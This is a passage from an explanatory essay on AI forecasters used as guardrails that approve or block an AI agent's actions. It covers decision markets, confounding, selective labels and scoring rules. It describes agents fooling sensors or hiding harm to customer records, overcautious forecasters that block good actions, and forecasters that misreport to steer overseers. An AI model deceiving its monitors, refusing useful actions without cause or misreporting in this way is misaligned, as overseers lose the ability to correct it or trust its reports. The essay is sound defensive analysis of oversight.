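The overseer has to rely instead on signs that an action's effects are hard to predict, such as a lack of similar actions in the records or disagreement between repeated forecasts. Forecasts disagree less often when they are better researched. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites work by Berman in which a supervising model had to settle large disagreements in 21% of cases, but in only 6% when the forecasters could search repeatedly. However, agreement is weaker evidence of predictability than it seems, because copies of a model that has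 never seen the backup code will all miss the same effect.

The loss from refusing actions depends on how many of them were good. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and the forecaster cannot predict 100 of them. Of those, 95 would each save an hour of work and 5 would do damage. Refusing all 100 loses 95 hours, so it is worthwhile only if the harmful actions would take more than 95 / 5 = 19 hours each to repair, on average. Repairs are likely to take that long if the actions can destroy customer records, but not if they only rearrange a test machine. In practice, the overseer does not know how many of the 100 actions are harmful, because nobody could predict what they would do.

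Refusing unpredictable plans also sacrifices more as agents improve, because more of their best plans will look like Move 37. A company that refuses these plans may lose business to one that accepts them. Farquhar and colleagues describe a trade-off between an agent's capacity for "novel excellence" and the strength of the evidence that its actions do good. An overseer can ease this trade-off by sending unpredictable actions to a person, or by asking the agent for a more familiar way to reach the same goal. In the log example, the agent might copy the old files to cheap storage and leave the originals in place until the next backup has succeeded.

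### Forecasts of disaster and forecasts of success

Hubinger and colleagues argue that an overseer can sometimes use a forecaster it does not fully trust, because predictions of bad outcomes are more believable than predictions of good ones. They say that people can't rely on a prediction that the world will appear great after a very powerful AI is deployed, but can probably rely on a prediction that the world will be ruined. Such a warning might be enough to persuade the developers to stop.

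A predictor learns to forecast what people will observe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Some plans lead to futures that look excellent on camera but are catastrophic. In the paper's example, a thief steals a diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, so the picture is the same as if the diamond had stayed in its vault. The model may have information about the theft and still correctly predict a picture of a diamond. An agent often has a reason to make a bad outcome look good, but seldom the reverse.

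The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose 10% of the plans that an overseer considers are ruinous, and the forecaster is always right about whether the sensors will show trouble in a year's time. Harmless plans show trouble 1% of the time. Let t be the probability that a ruinous plan looks fine. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a plan is ruinous, given that the forecaster predicts trouble, is

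0.1(1 − t) / [0.1(1 − t) + 0.9 × 0.01]

and, given that the forecaster predicts that everything will look fine, it is

0.1t / [0.1t + 0.9 × 0.99]

| Chance that a ruinous plan looks fine (t) | Risk after a forecast of trouble | Risk after a forecast that all looks fine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | 0% |
| 50% | 85% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 53% | 9.2% |
| 100% | 0% | 10.1% |

Even if a forecaster misses nine in ten ruinous plans, a forecast of trouble raises the risk of ruin from 10% to 53%, while a reassuring forecast lowers it only to 9.2%. The overseer should treat a warning as a reason to stop and give reassurance almost no weight.

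A similar asymmetry holds for an honest but weak forecaster. When it warns of danger, it can name the mechanism, such as a backup program that needs the old logs, and a person can check the code. If it finds no danger, the overseer has nothing to check and learns only that this forecaster did not find a path to harm.

The argument fails in several situations, including the one in the last row of the table, where the agent is capable enough to keep everything looking normal. Such an agent never triggers a true warning, so every forecast of trouble is a false alarm. Hubinger and colleagues accept this limit and expect their approach to catch only systems that are incapable of this deception.

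An overcautious forecaster also makes warnings less informative. If t is 50% and the forecaster predicts trouble for 20% of harmless plans instead of 1%, the chance that a plan it warns about is harmful falls from 85% to 22%. Warnings are also less trustworthy if somebody gains from a refusal. When an overseer must choose one of three plans, warnings about two of them effectively recommend the third, so an agent that prefers the third has a reason to make the others look dangerous.

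Hubinger and colleagues also limit how far ahead they would trust such a model. When very powerful AI is close, they consider it unsafe to use predictions of long-term consequences to choose between actions. Predictions over a few days to a week might still be safe, though they call even these quite risky.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

Whether a forecaster is capable enough also depends on how well AI systems forecast today. Researchers usually compare them with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test with 1,000 regularly updated questions about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have read the answers. Expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model in the first results.

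The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters' remaining lead at 0.017 on the Brier score, or about a year of AI progress. By the Brier formula, a forecaster would lose that much by reporting a probability 13 percentage points away from the true one on every question. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed. The best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

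Metaculus found a similar change by asking its bots and a team of ten professional forecasters the same questions. In its head-to-head score, zero means equal accuracy and a negative number means the people did better. The ten best bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest score, −0.26. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 93% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding weaker bots did not help.

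The forecaster Robert de Neufville used to doubt that language models could compete with human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he reports changing his mind after AI agents took five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition that August, though he also works with a company that makes one of those agents.

#### Results by type of question

The Metaculus analysis of spring 2026 separates the results by type of question.

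| Type of question | Score in second quarter of 2025 | Score in spring 2026 | Questions in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.51 | 63 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.02 | 9 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.47 | 21 |

The bots did best at estimating quantities, but Metaculus warns that these samples are small. The professionals scored higher on 64% of all questions, but the bots nearly made up for it because many of their wins were by larger margins.

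ForecastBench instead divides its questions into dataset questions and market questions. Dataset questions come from regular series of figures, such as share prices and economic statistics, and AI systems matched the superforecasters on them in May 2026. Market questions come from prediction platforms and more often concern unusual events that require judgement. In July, Cassi AI's system became the first identified system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

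The superforecasters' overall score in this comparison depends heavily on a small number of questions. *The copier line*, an analysis from August 2026, notes that their 57 market questions count as much toward that score as their 521 dataset questions.

Good Judgment objects that AI forecasters rely on market prices, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome. Its *Not So Fast* gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023, when markets suddenly expected the US central bank to stop raising interest rates. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right, whereas an AI that follows the market would have changed its forecast to match.

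The comparison with superforecasters is also indirect, because they last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024 and the Forecasting Research Institute has to estimate how they would do on the current ones. The institute planned a new round for autumn 2026.

An earlier paper, *AIA Forecaster* (2025), from the investment firm Bridgewater, reported accuracy equal to that of superforecasters, but on questions that already had answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* described this result as inconclusive, partly because 1.65% of the system's search results had leaked later information. The newer live tests avoid such leaks.

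#### Results by horizon

These tests mostly cover short horizons. Metaculus ran its spring tournament from January to mid-April and asked about events up to May, so no forecast reached much further than four months. A seven-month wait for an audit is outside that range. ForecastBench adds a system to its main table fifty days after the system submits its forecasts. Parity over weeks and months does not establish parity over years, because that depends on the kind of generalization Christiano was unsure about.

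### Why skill with public questions may not carry over

Thousands of people write about an election or a share price, and a market often already gives the outcome a probability, but a forecaster will find neither source for the deletion of one company's logs. AI forecasters depend heavily on research. In a live test of the AIA system, removing its search tool made its Brier score 3.6 times as large. About a third of the winning bots in the autumn 2025 tournament also looked up similar questions that already had answers, while none of the other bots did. An overseer can fill some of the gap with incident reports, internal documents and records of past actions, but these will be scarcest for actions that nobody has tried before.

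Some habits that improve scores on public questions could also do harm in a guardrail. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. But an agent's action is itself a change, and the overseer needs to know whether it will break something that has worked for years.

Many winning bots also cap their forecasts to avoid probabilities very close to 0% or 100%, which protects them from the large penalty for a confident mistake. But if a bot never goes below 2%, an overseer cannot use its forecasts to tell a 2% risk from a 0.01% risk. That difference matters a great deal when the harm is the loss of every customer record.

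A trusted forecaster can also become out of date, and an overseer may want to keep using the old version because it has tested that one. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a benchmark called Daily Oracle, on which models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. Letting the models look up recent articles made the drop smaller but did not eliminate it. Company software changes too, so a forecaster that learned how the backup program worked last year may be wrong about it now.

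Finally, most public forecasting questions are about what will happen, while an overseer asks what an action would change. A typical question on Metaculus was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. A forecaster can answer it well from past deliveries and recent news without knowing what would happen if Tesla halved its prices.

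## Asking what an action would cause, not what tends to accompany it

A forecaster can be right about what follows each action and still lead an overseer to choose the wrong one. Suppose an agent manages a company's database and can either restart it overnight or leave it running. The database showed signs of trouble on 100 out of 1,000 nights, and the agent restarted it on 90 of those. It never restarted the database on the other 900 nights.

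| Night | Agent's choice | Nights | Outages next day | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble | Restart | 90 | 36 | 40% |
| Trouble | Leave running | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Quiet | Leave running | 900 | 9 | 1% |

A forecaster without access to the signs of trouble can only compare nights with a restart to nights without one. The outage rate is 36 / 90 = 40% after a restart and 17 / 910 = 1.9% otherwise. Both conditional forecasts are accurate, but an overseer who ranked the actions by them would forbid restarts, even though restarts halve the risk on troubled nights. The trouble on those nights is a confounder, a factor that influences both the choice of action and the outcome.

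Prediction markets can produce the same error even when every trader knows the true causal effects. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 LessWrong post by Anders_H, shows this with an invented US election and seven equally likely scenarios. A nuclear attack happens in two of the scenarios whoever wins, so the causal risk is 2/7, or about 29%, for both candidates. But Clinton wins in three scenarios, one of which includes an attack, and Bush wins in the other four, one of which includes an attack. Conditional prices would therefore put the risk at 33% with Clinton and 25% with Bush.

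One remedy is to run a separate market for each value of the confounder and average the results. Anders_H doubted that this was practical, because traders may disagree about what the confounders are and the number of markets grows exponentially with the number of confounders. Ten yes-or-no confounders would require 1,024 markets for each action. The other remedy he considered was to commit in advance to letting the market alone decide.

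### The two-coin market

In *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued that conditional markets have the same problems as observational studies. In 2025, Dynomight proposed a thought experiment in which the market makes the decision. Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money prediction site Manifold, turned it into a real market.

Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Traders can buy contracts on either coin. Twenty-four hours before trading ends, the organizer announces whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails. After trading ends, the organizer flips the coin with the higher closing price, and its contracts pay $1 if it lands heads. Everyone who bought contracts on the other coin gets their money back.

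Consider someone who buys a B contract for x dollars before the announcement. If B is the always-heads coin, its price rises above A's, the organizer flips it and the buyer makes 1 − x. If B is the always-tails coin, its price collapses, the organizer flips A and the buyer gets a refund. The expected profit is

0.59 × (1 − x) + 0.41 × 0

which is positive for every price below $1. Traders therefore have a reason to keep bidding B up towards 100%. A's price stays near 60%, because A still lands heads 60% of the time when it is chosen.

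B's price is correct as a conditional forecast, since B always lands heads if the market picks it. But anyone who used the early prices to choose a coin would pick the one with the lower chance of heads. Here that lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. But if B had only a 10% chance of being the always-heads coin, the expected profit would be 0.1 × (1 − x), which is still positive at any price below $1. The early price would then be higher for a coin with a 10% chance of heads than for one with a 60% chance.

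*Experiments with Futarchy*, an article from the site's newsletter, reports that traders quickly pushed B to 90%. Another user set up derivative markets on both coins, but the large gap in the main market remained. After the organizer revealed what B was, the closing prices did match the causal probabilities.

### Hanson's reply

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that basing decisions on these prices would be a mistake. "Futarchy" is his word for governing by decision markets. He attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set a price but before someone decides. A decision based only on information already in the price cannot reveal anything further. Hanson says he has discussed the problem since 1999, and he offers several ways to avoid it.

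- **Decide at once.** The decision maker announces the decision just before making it, so traders need not fear that it will depend on later information.
- **Let insiders trade.** People who know what the decision maker knows can then move the price until it includes that information.
- **Randomize some decisions.** A decision made by rolling dice reveals nothing about the world.

In an earlier post, *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also suggested averaging prices over a short, known period and paying traders more for information just before that period, so that they do not hold the information back.

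His analysis of the coins includes a probability α that the wrong coin wins after the announcement. B's early price then works out as

0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α]

The price is 100% when α = 0 and about 90% when α = 14%, which matches the price seen on Manifold. When α = 50%, the choice is a coin flip and the price equals the causal figure of 59%.

Dynomight had also described a harder version in which nobody knows when the decision will come. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market settles immediately and an equal chance that the organizer reveals what B is. A buyer of B at price x, while B is in the lead, expects to make

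0.5 × (0.59 − x) + 0.5 × 0.59 × (1 − x)

which is zero at x = 74 cents. B is therefore overpriced even at the moment of decision. Hanson's solution is to run a new market just before each possible decision, with three options: A, B or wait. If the announcement is certain to come and waiting costs nothing, waiting gives a 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6 = 84% chance of heads, while A and B give 60% and 59%. The value of future information then appears in the price of waiting instead of inflating the price of B. An overseer can do the same by including "investigate first" among the actions it asks about.

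#### How common the bias is

Hanson considers the bias rare. His example is a board deciding whether to dismiss a chief executive. The board knows exactly what the company's shares would be worth in either case, while traders know only the range of possibilities. Prices can then favour keeping the executive even when the traders' own information supports dismissal. Hanson designed this case to be as bad as possible, and found that the problem seldom arose when he varied the relationship between the two share values, but his diagrams may not resemble real decisions. An AI agent that knows more than its overseer is uncomfortably close to Hanson's bad case.

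The Manifold article also treats the coins as an edge case, because they require exactly known odds, an announcement before the market closes and a market that alone determines the decision. It describes another experiment, in which traders used a decision market to play rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles, who fixed each move before trading opened. The traders won 4–3. A team that chose its moves at random would win such a contest half the time, so the result is weak evidence of how well decision markets work.

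### Whether it helps to put the market in charge

If the market makes the decision, no outside decision maker can act on private information. Critics replied in early 2026 that the traders still have private information and that the market's decision reveals some of it.

Suppose a market decides whether a company deletes its old logs, and there is a 50% chance of an audit. The company would fail an audit 60% of the time without the logs and 40% of the time with them. The causal risk of failure is therefore 30% if the company deletes the logs and 20% if it keeps them, so it should keep them. But some traders have heard hints about whether an audit is coming. Other traders expect these hints to lead the market to approve deletion in 80% of the cases without an audit and only 20% of the cases with one. Approval is then evidence that no audit is coming. The conditional risk of failure is 0.2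 × 60% = 12% after approval and 0.8 × 40% = 32% after rejection, so deletion looks much safer.

A trader who ignored this and bet on the causal figures would lose money on average. The effect is strongest when information is scattered among many people, which is also when a market is most useful to an overseer.

However, traders learn something new about the audit from approval only while the result is in doubt. If everyone can see that the market is about to approve deletion, the approval itself adds no information, and the price should move back towards 30%. A trader whose own purchase decides the result also cannot treat it as evidence of what others know. Letting the market decide can therefore reduce the bias near closing time, but it does not guarantee that the prices measure the effect of deletion.

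### What it costs to decide at random

Dynomight's version of randomizing uses a 20-sided die. If it shows 1 to 19, the organizer cancels all bets and chooses an action however they like, including by looking at the prices. If it shows 20, the bets count and a coin flip determines the action. Traders then have to forecast the result of a randomized trial, in which the choice of action cannot depend on a confounder.

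The bets must count only in the cases decided at random. If a coin flip settled 5% of the log decisions but the bets counted in all of them, the 80% in the example would fall only to 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 50% = 78.5%. The conditional risk of deletion would rise from 12% to 12.9%, still far below the true 30%.

Hanson suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the changes that the market would otherwise accept, which usually does less damage than randomly making changes. However, this gives good estimates only of what happens without a change. If an AI overseer randomly blocked actions that looked safe, it would do little damage but would not reveal what those actions would cause.

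Trying actions at random is expensive if they can do serious damage. Suppose an overseer makes 1% of its decisions by coin flip, and the worse option costs $100,000 more than the better one. The average cost is 0.01 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $500 per decision. The overseer can lower this cost by randomizing less often, but traders then have less reason to do research.

*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a LessWrong post, proposes making only 0.1% of decisions at random. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it is a sign of.) Traders' research would then pay off in only one market in a thousand, so a $10,000 subsidy for them would have to become $10 million. The organizer would get this money back if the market were cancelled, and the post estimates that an insurer could cover it for about $10,010. Another option is to run 1,000 markets at once and let only one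 count.

Readers of the post objected that traders would still have to tie up money that could earn interest elsewhere. They also worried that someone could distort a price cheaply, since that person would get their money back 99.9% of the time. According to the post, the larger subsidies make correcting such a price equally profitable on average, though traders' returns would vary much more. Nobody can use the method for decisions they do not control, such as whether another company will sue them.

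In *Mantic Monday* (January 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander proposes an alternative that needs no random decisions. He would add a second set of markets to predict what the conditional prices will be just before the decision. In his example, one party's policies would raise economic growth by three percentage points more than the other's, but a possible oil find would help both the economy and the other party's election chances. Ordinary conditional prices differ by only 1.44 points. By the eve of the election, everyone knows whether there is oil, so the prices that day differ by the full three points, and so do today's predictions of them. For coin B, such a market should give 0.59 × $1 + 0.41 × $0 = 59 cents, the correct figure, even if the ordinary conditional price stayed at 90 cents. Alexander acknowledges that the method fails if the confounder is still hidden on the eve of the decision.

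### What an AI agent's proposal reveals

An agent's proposal is evidence about what the agent knows and wants. In the earlier server example, deleting logs leads to a failed audit 60% of the time on customer servers and never on test machines. The two kinds are equally common, and the forecaster cannot tell them apart.

| Who chooses the server | Share of deletions on customer servers | Risk of a failed audit |
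|---|---|---|
| A random draw | 50% | 30% |
| An agent that avoids customer servers | 10% | 6% |
| An agent that wants to hide what it did with customer records | 90% | 54% |

An action can therefore be much less or much more likely to do harm when this agent proposed it than when someone ordered it at random. Which of these two risks an overseer needs to know depends on how it will use the forecast.

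When deciding whether to approve an action, the overseer needs the risk given that the agent proposed it. The proposal has already happened, and ignoring it would mean treating the last two agents in the table alike. But the forecaster must not treat the overseer's permission as evidence of safety. Suppose a human reviewer has been checking every proposal and stopping the dangerous ones. The actions that got through were mostly harmless, so a forecaster that learns from them will predict a low risk for every action it expects to get through. If the overseer removes the reviewer because of these forecasts, they will no longer be accurate.

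Dynomight describes a similar distortion in a market on whether a blogger will readmit banned commenters. An assistant forwards only the appeals whose market odds of success are at least 80%, and bets on the others are void. Traders can then bid even hopeless appeals up towards 80%. One reader objected that 80% is not a guaranteed minimum, because better-informed traders could profit from anyone who bid this way blindly.

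Forecasts that rely on an agent's past proposals also become unreliable when its developers retrain it. Finding out what kind of server the agent has chosen is safer. The risk is then either 0% or 60%, depending on the kind of server and not on who proposed the deletion.

To compare actions, the overseer needs to know the risk of each one if someone imposed it in the present situation. A forecast "given that the agent restarts the database" describes nights when the database is in trouble, while a forecast given that the agent leaves it alone describes mostly quiet nights. The overseer can still use the agent's recommendation, as long as it informs both forecasts equally. If the agent recommends a restart, the database is probably in trouble, and in that situation the risk is 40% with a restart and 80% without one.

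Approval rewards need the same kind of causal forecast, for the situation the agent faced. If the reward were the negative of the conditional risk, a restart would earn −0.40 and leaving the database alone −0.019, so training would teach the agent never to restart. If the reward instead compared each action with doing nothing in the same situation, a restart on a troubled night would earn +0.40. More generally, training on conditional forecasts would favour actions that usually accompany good circumstances, whether or not they help.

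### The outcomes that blocking hides

When a guardrail blocks an action, nobody sees what the action would have done, so the guardrail's records show outcomes only for actions it allowed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem (a label is the recorded outcome of a case). Bail is the usual example. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains that records show whether a defendant failed to appear in court only if a judge released that person, and judges may act on information missing from the records. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a related problem in medicine called verification bias: if only some patients receive a definitive diagnosis, a test can look more or less accurate than it is.

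Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 deletions, 700 of temporary files and 300 of shared folders. A reviewer asks colleagues which shared folders they still use, then blocks 200 of those 300 deletions. The records include the folder names but not the colleagues' answers. Suppose also that 80 of the 200 blocked deletions would have done harm, though in practice nobody would know that number.

| Type of deletion | Proposed | Allowed | Harmful among those allowed | Harmful if all were allowed |
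|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary files | 700 | 700 | 7 (1%) | 7 (1%) |
| Shared folders | 300 | 100 | 2 (2%) | 82 (27%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 9 (1.1%) | 89 (8.9%) |

A forecaster trained on the 800 known outcomes will estimate the risk of deleting a shared folder at 2%. If the company replaces the reviewer with this forecaster, it can expect 82 harmful deletions of shared folders instead of 2. A test on more outcomes from the same process would not expose the error, because 2% is the correct rate among the deletions the reviewer allowed.

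Errors in the other direction, where the forecaster wrongly rates an action as dangerous, can last even longer, because the overseer blocks the action and never finds out that it was safe. When an action is wrongly rated as safe, the overseer allows it and eventually sees the harm. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes this problem in a proposed AI system where a fast component decides which actions the rest of the system may carry out, and then learns only from those actions.

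*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small mathematical example. A model with one parameter accepts only people who have a certain feature, and all of them have good outcomes. Retraining on those people raises the parameter to its maximum, because the data include no rejected people whose outcomes could have lowered it.

### Finding out about blocked actions

The most direct remedy is to approve some of the blocked actions at random. If the company let through one in ten of the 200 blocked deletions, it could expect 8 of the 20 to do harm. The estimated risk would be around 40%, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Halving that error would take 80 deletions, about 32 of them harmful. Such harm is acceptable if the company can restore the folders from a copy within minutes, but not if the deletions are permanent.

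The random choice has to include actions that the forecaster rates badly. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* points out that randomizing only among actions above a cut-off gives those below it no chance of running, and proposes a minimum probability of execution for every candidate. An overseer cannot accept that minimum for actions that might destroy the company's records. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes a similar point about bail, where some defendants may be ineligible for release. The usual statistical corrections assume that every kind of case has some chance of being observed, so random approval of low-stakes actions provides no direct evidence about high-stakes ones.

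A sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, lets the overseer run even dangerous actions. The company could delete all 200 folders there and see which programs stop working. But somebody has to build the copy and keep it up to date. It also shows only the effects it can reproduce, so the company would not learn from it that a colleague needs one of the folders next month.

An overseer that cannot test everything must choose which hidden outcomes to reveal. *Hidden Tails* (2026) ranks them by how much uncertainty about the risk each test would remove per unit of cost, and shows that this is the best way to divide a budget when the forecaster and the risk threshold are fixed. A cheap test on a common kind of action may therefore be worth more than an expensive test on a rare one.

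Companies with several reviewers can sometimes learn from how their decisions differ. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reviews work that compared lenient and strict judges who received cases almost at random. A lenient reviewer's records show what happens after some of the actions that a strict reviewer would block, but not after those that every reviewer blocks. Other researchers assume a bad outcome wherever reviewers consistently reject a case, so the forecaster repeats any mistake that all the reviewers share.

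#### Calculating bounds

If no test is possible, the overseer can still calculate a range for the risk. In the example, anywhere from none to all of the 200 blocked deletions could have done harm, so the risk of deleting a shared folder is between 0.7% (2 of 300) and 67% (202 of 300). This range requires no assumptions, but it is too wide to be much use. If the overseer assumes that between 2% and 40% of the blocked deletions would have done harm, the range narrows to between 2% and 27%.

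*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range, not a single estimate, when the decision maker has information that is missing from the records. Its single estimates assume that the records contain everything relevant to which outcomes are missing, and that every kind of case has some chance of being allowed. The first assumption fails here because the reviewer draws on conversations with colleagues that are not in the records.

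Bounds are least informative about rare disasters. *Hidden Tails* measures these by the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%, which would be 50 of 1,000 proposals. If 200 outcomes are hidden, all 50 could be among them, so without further assumptions the upper bound is the largest loss the overseer considers possible.

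## Scoring forecasters when their forecasts decide what is done

Selection effects can mislead an overseer even when every forecaster is honest. Rewarding forecasters for accuracy can also encourage dishonesty when their forecasts determine which action the overseer takes. A forecaster can get a higher score by steering the overseer towards an action whose result is easy to predict, even if the forecaster is separate from the agent, has no stake in the decision and wants only a high score.

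### How a lie can earn more than the truth

The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described the problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). In their example, one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%. Suppose these are two ways to repair a database, A and B, and the overseer picks the one with the higher predicted chance of success. The forecaster knows the true figures. It is scored by a strictly proper rule, 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.

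| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Overseer picks | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | A | 1 + log 0.5 = 0.70 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | B | 1 + 0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75 = 0.756 |

The overseer never tries repair A, so the lie goes unpunished, and the accurate forecast for B leaves the forecaster with a faultless record.

The forecaster expects a better score from B because its result is more predictable. The Brier score creates the same incentive, since an honest forecast of an event with probability q has an expected squared error of q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for A and 0.19 for B.

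A guardrail that blocks risky actions has a similar weakness. Suppose it blocks any action with a predicted risk above 20%, and the forecaster scores zero on blocked actions. If the overseer penalizes the forecaster by the Brier error on each allowed action, the forecaster can avoid every penalty by always predicting a high risk. If the overseer instead rewards it with 1 minus the Brier error, the forecaster loses reward whenever the guardrail blocks an action. For an action with a true risk of 25%, an honest forecast scores zero, while a forecast of 20% gets the action approved and scores 0.81 on average.

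### Why a better scoring rule is not enough

Othman and Sandholm proved that if the overseer always picks the action that looks best, no scoring rule can make honesty about every action strictly optimal for a single forecaster. Suppose two forecasters both believe that action A succeeds 50% of the time, but one believes that action B succeeds 25% of the time and the other believes 20%. The overseer picks A whichever of these two reports it receives. Since the forecasters agree about A, they agree on the expected score of each report. But if honesty were strictly optimal, the first forecaster would expect a higher score for reporting 25% and the second would expect a higher score for reporting 20%, which is a contradiction.

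A weaker goal is for the forecaster to be honest about the chosen action and have no reason to lie about the others. Othman and Sandholm showed that even this is impossible with one forecaster if the rule is symmetric, meaning that it gives equally accurate forecasts of success and failure the same score. Under a strictly proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected score is a strictly convex function of the true probability. Symmetry makes this function equal at complementary probabilities, such as 25% and 75%, so its minimum is at 50%. The forecaster therefore expects a lower score from an action that succeeds half the time than from one that succeeds a quarter of the time.

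A scoring rule that gives higher scores for success can avoid this result, but the overseer is then partly rewarding good outcomes, as when it rewards an expert for recommending the right action. To do this, the overseer must put a value on each outcome.

### The same lie in a decision market

Market scoring rules pay each forecaster for improving on the previous forecast, but this does not remove the problem. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen and colleagues give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current market forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and a 2/5 chance for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes solar has only a 1/3 chance.

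If the expert corrects only the solar forecast, the company invests in wind. The solar market is then void and the expert did not change the wind forecast, so the expert earns 0 for being honest. The expert can instead correct the solar forecast and falsely claim that wind has no chance of making a profit. The company then invests in solar despite the accurate solar forecast, and the expert collects the reward for correcting that forecast. The quadratic score used here counts the squared error for both profit and loss, so the expected reward is 2 × (2/3 − 1/3)² = 2/9.

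### Giving every action some chance

Chen and colleagues solve this by making the decision partly random:

1. Forecasters predict the result of each action.
2. The overseer uses the final forecasts to give each action a probability, which can be very small but never zero.
3. A random draw picks the action.
4. The overseer divides each forecaster's score by the probability that the chosen action had.

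If an action has probability φ of being chosen, a forecast about it that would normally score s scores s/φ instead. The forecaster receives this score only if the action is chosen, so its expected value is φ × s/φ = s. On average, each forecast therefore scores the same as it would in a separate prediction market that always resolved, and the forecaster gains nothing by steering the decision.

Suppose the energy company gives the better-looking option a 90% chance and the other a 10% chance.

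| Expert's report | Payment if the draw picks wind | Payment if the draw picks solar | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | (2/9) / 0.1 = 2.22 | 0.22 |
| Claims that wind cannot make a profit | −0.32 / 0.1 = −3.2 | (2/9) / 0.9 = 0.25 | −0.10 |

A forecaster who lies about wind now loses more than they gain. Chen and colleagues compare the overseer to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will prepare equally for every question only if the assistant might grade any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be graded.

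The forecasters do not need to know in advance how likely the overseer is to take each action, but they must believe that every action has some chance of being taken. Chen and colleagues prove that a market cannot avoid this requirement, because forecasters have no incentive to be accurate about an action that the overseer will never take.

#### The cost of random decisions

The overseer sometimes has to take an action that everyone expects to go badly. It can do this less often, but the payments to forecasters then vary more. Suppose a forecaster's improvement to the forecast for a bad action is worth $10.

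| Chance of taking the bad action | Payment if taken | Standard deviation of the payment | Times taken in 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20 | $10 | 5,000 |
| 10% | $100 | $30 | 1,000 |
| 1% | $1,000 | about $100 | 100 |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | about $316 | 10 |

The average payment is $10 in every row, but in the last row the forecaster usually gets nothing.

Forecasters can also lose large amounts. *Securities Based Decision Markets* gives an example with a logarithmic score in which a forecaster moves a prediction from 50% to 88%. If the event does not happen, the forecaster loses about 1.4 units before weighting. If the action had only a 1% chance of being chosen, weighting raises the loss to about 143 units. The organizer can instead sell traders securities that they pay for in full. In the same example, this limits traders' losses to about 2 units but raises the organizer's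 largest possible loss from about 57 units to 198.

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, adds that people often cannot commit to taking a terrible action if a random draw picks it. If forecasters expect the overseer to back out, the action's real probability is zero and they lose their incentive to be honest about it. Rare actions also provide little training data for an AI forecaster. An action with a one-in-a-million chance produces, on average, one scored example per million decisions.

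### Forecasts that change what they predict

Random draws address forecasts that influence a choice between listed actions. A forecast can also change its own outcome when nobody has asked about specific actions, which researchers call performative prediction. Suppose customers withdraw their money when they hear a famous forecaster's prediction about their bank, so that the probability of the bank failing is 30% plus half the probability announced. A forecast of 60% is self-consistent, since 30% + 30% = 60%, and has an expected Brier error of 0.24. A forecast of 100% raises the true probability to 80% and lowers the expected error to 0.20. The forecaster therefore has an incentive to announce falsely that the bank is certain to fail, which makes failure more likely.

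Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the report with the highest expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes after making it. For yes-or-no questions, they prove that a suitable scoring rule can make the best report as close to self-consistent as the overseer wants, provided that the forecaster's influence is limited. One rule that does this for the bank pays e^(kp) × (1 + k(x − p)), where p is the forecast, x is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it does not, and a larger k makes the rule steeper. The best report is then 0.6 + 1/k, or 62% when k = 50. However, with k = 50, the payments at a forecast of 90% are about three million times as large as those at 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that no scoring rule can provide the same guarantee for questions with more than two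 possible outcomes.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts. In that model, strictly proper scoring rules still don't prevent manipulation, but a simple class of other rules discourages it.

#### When no forecast can be correct

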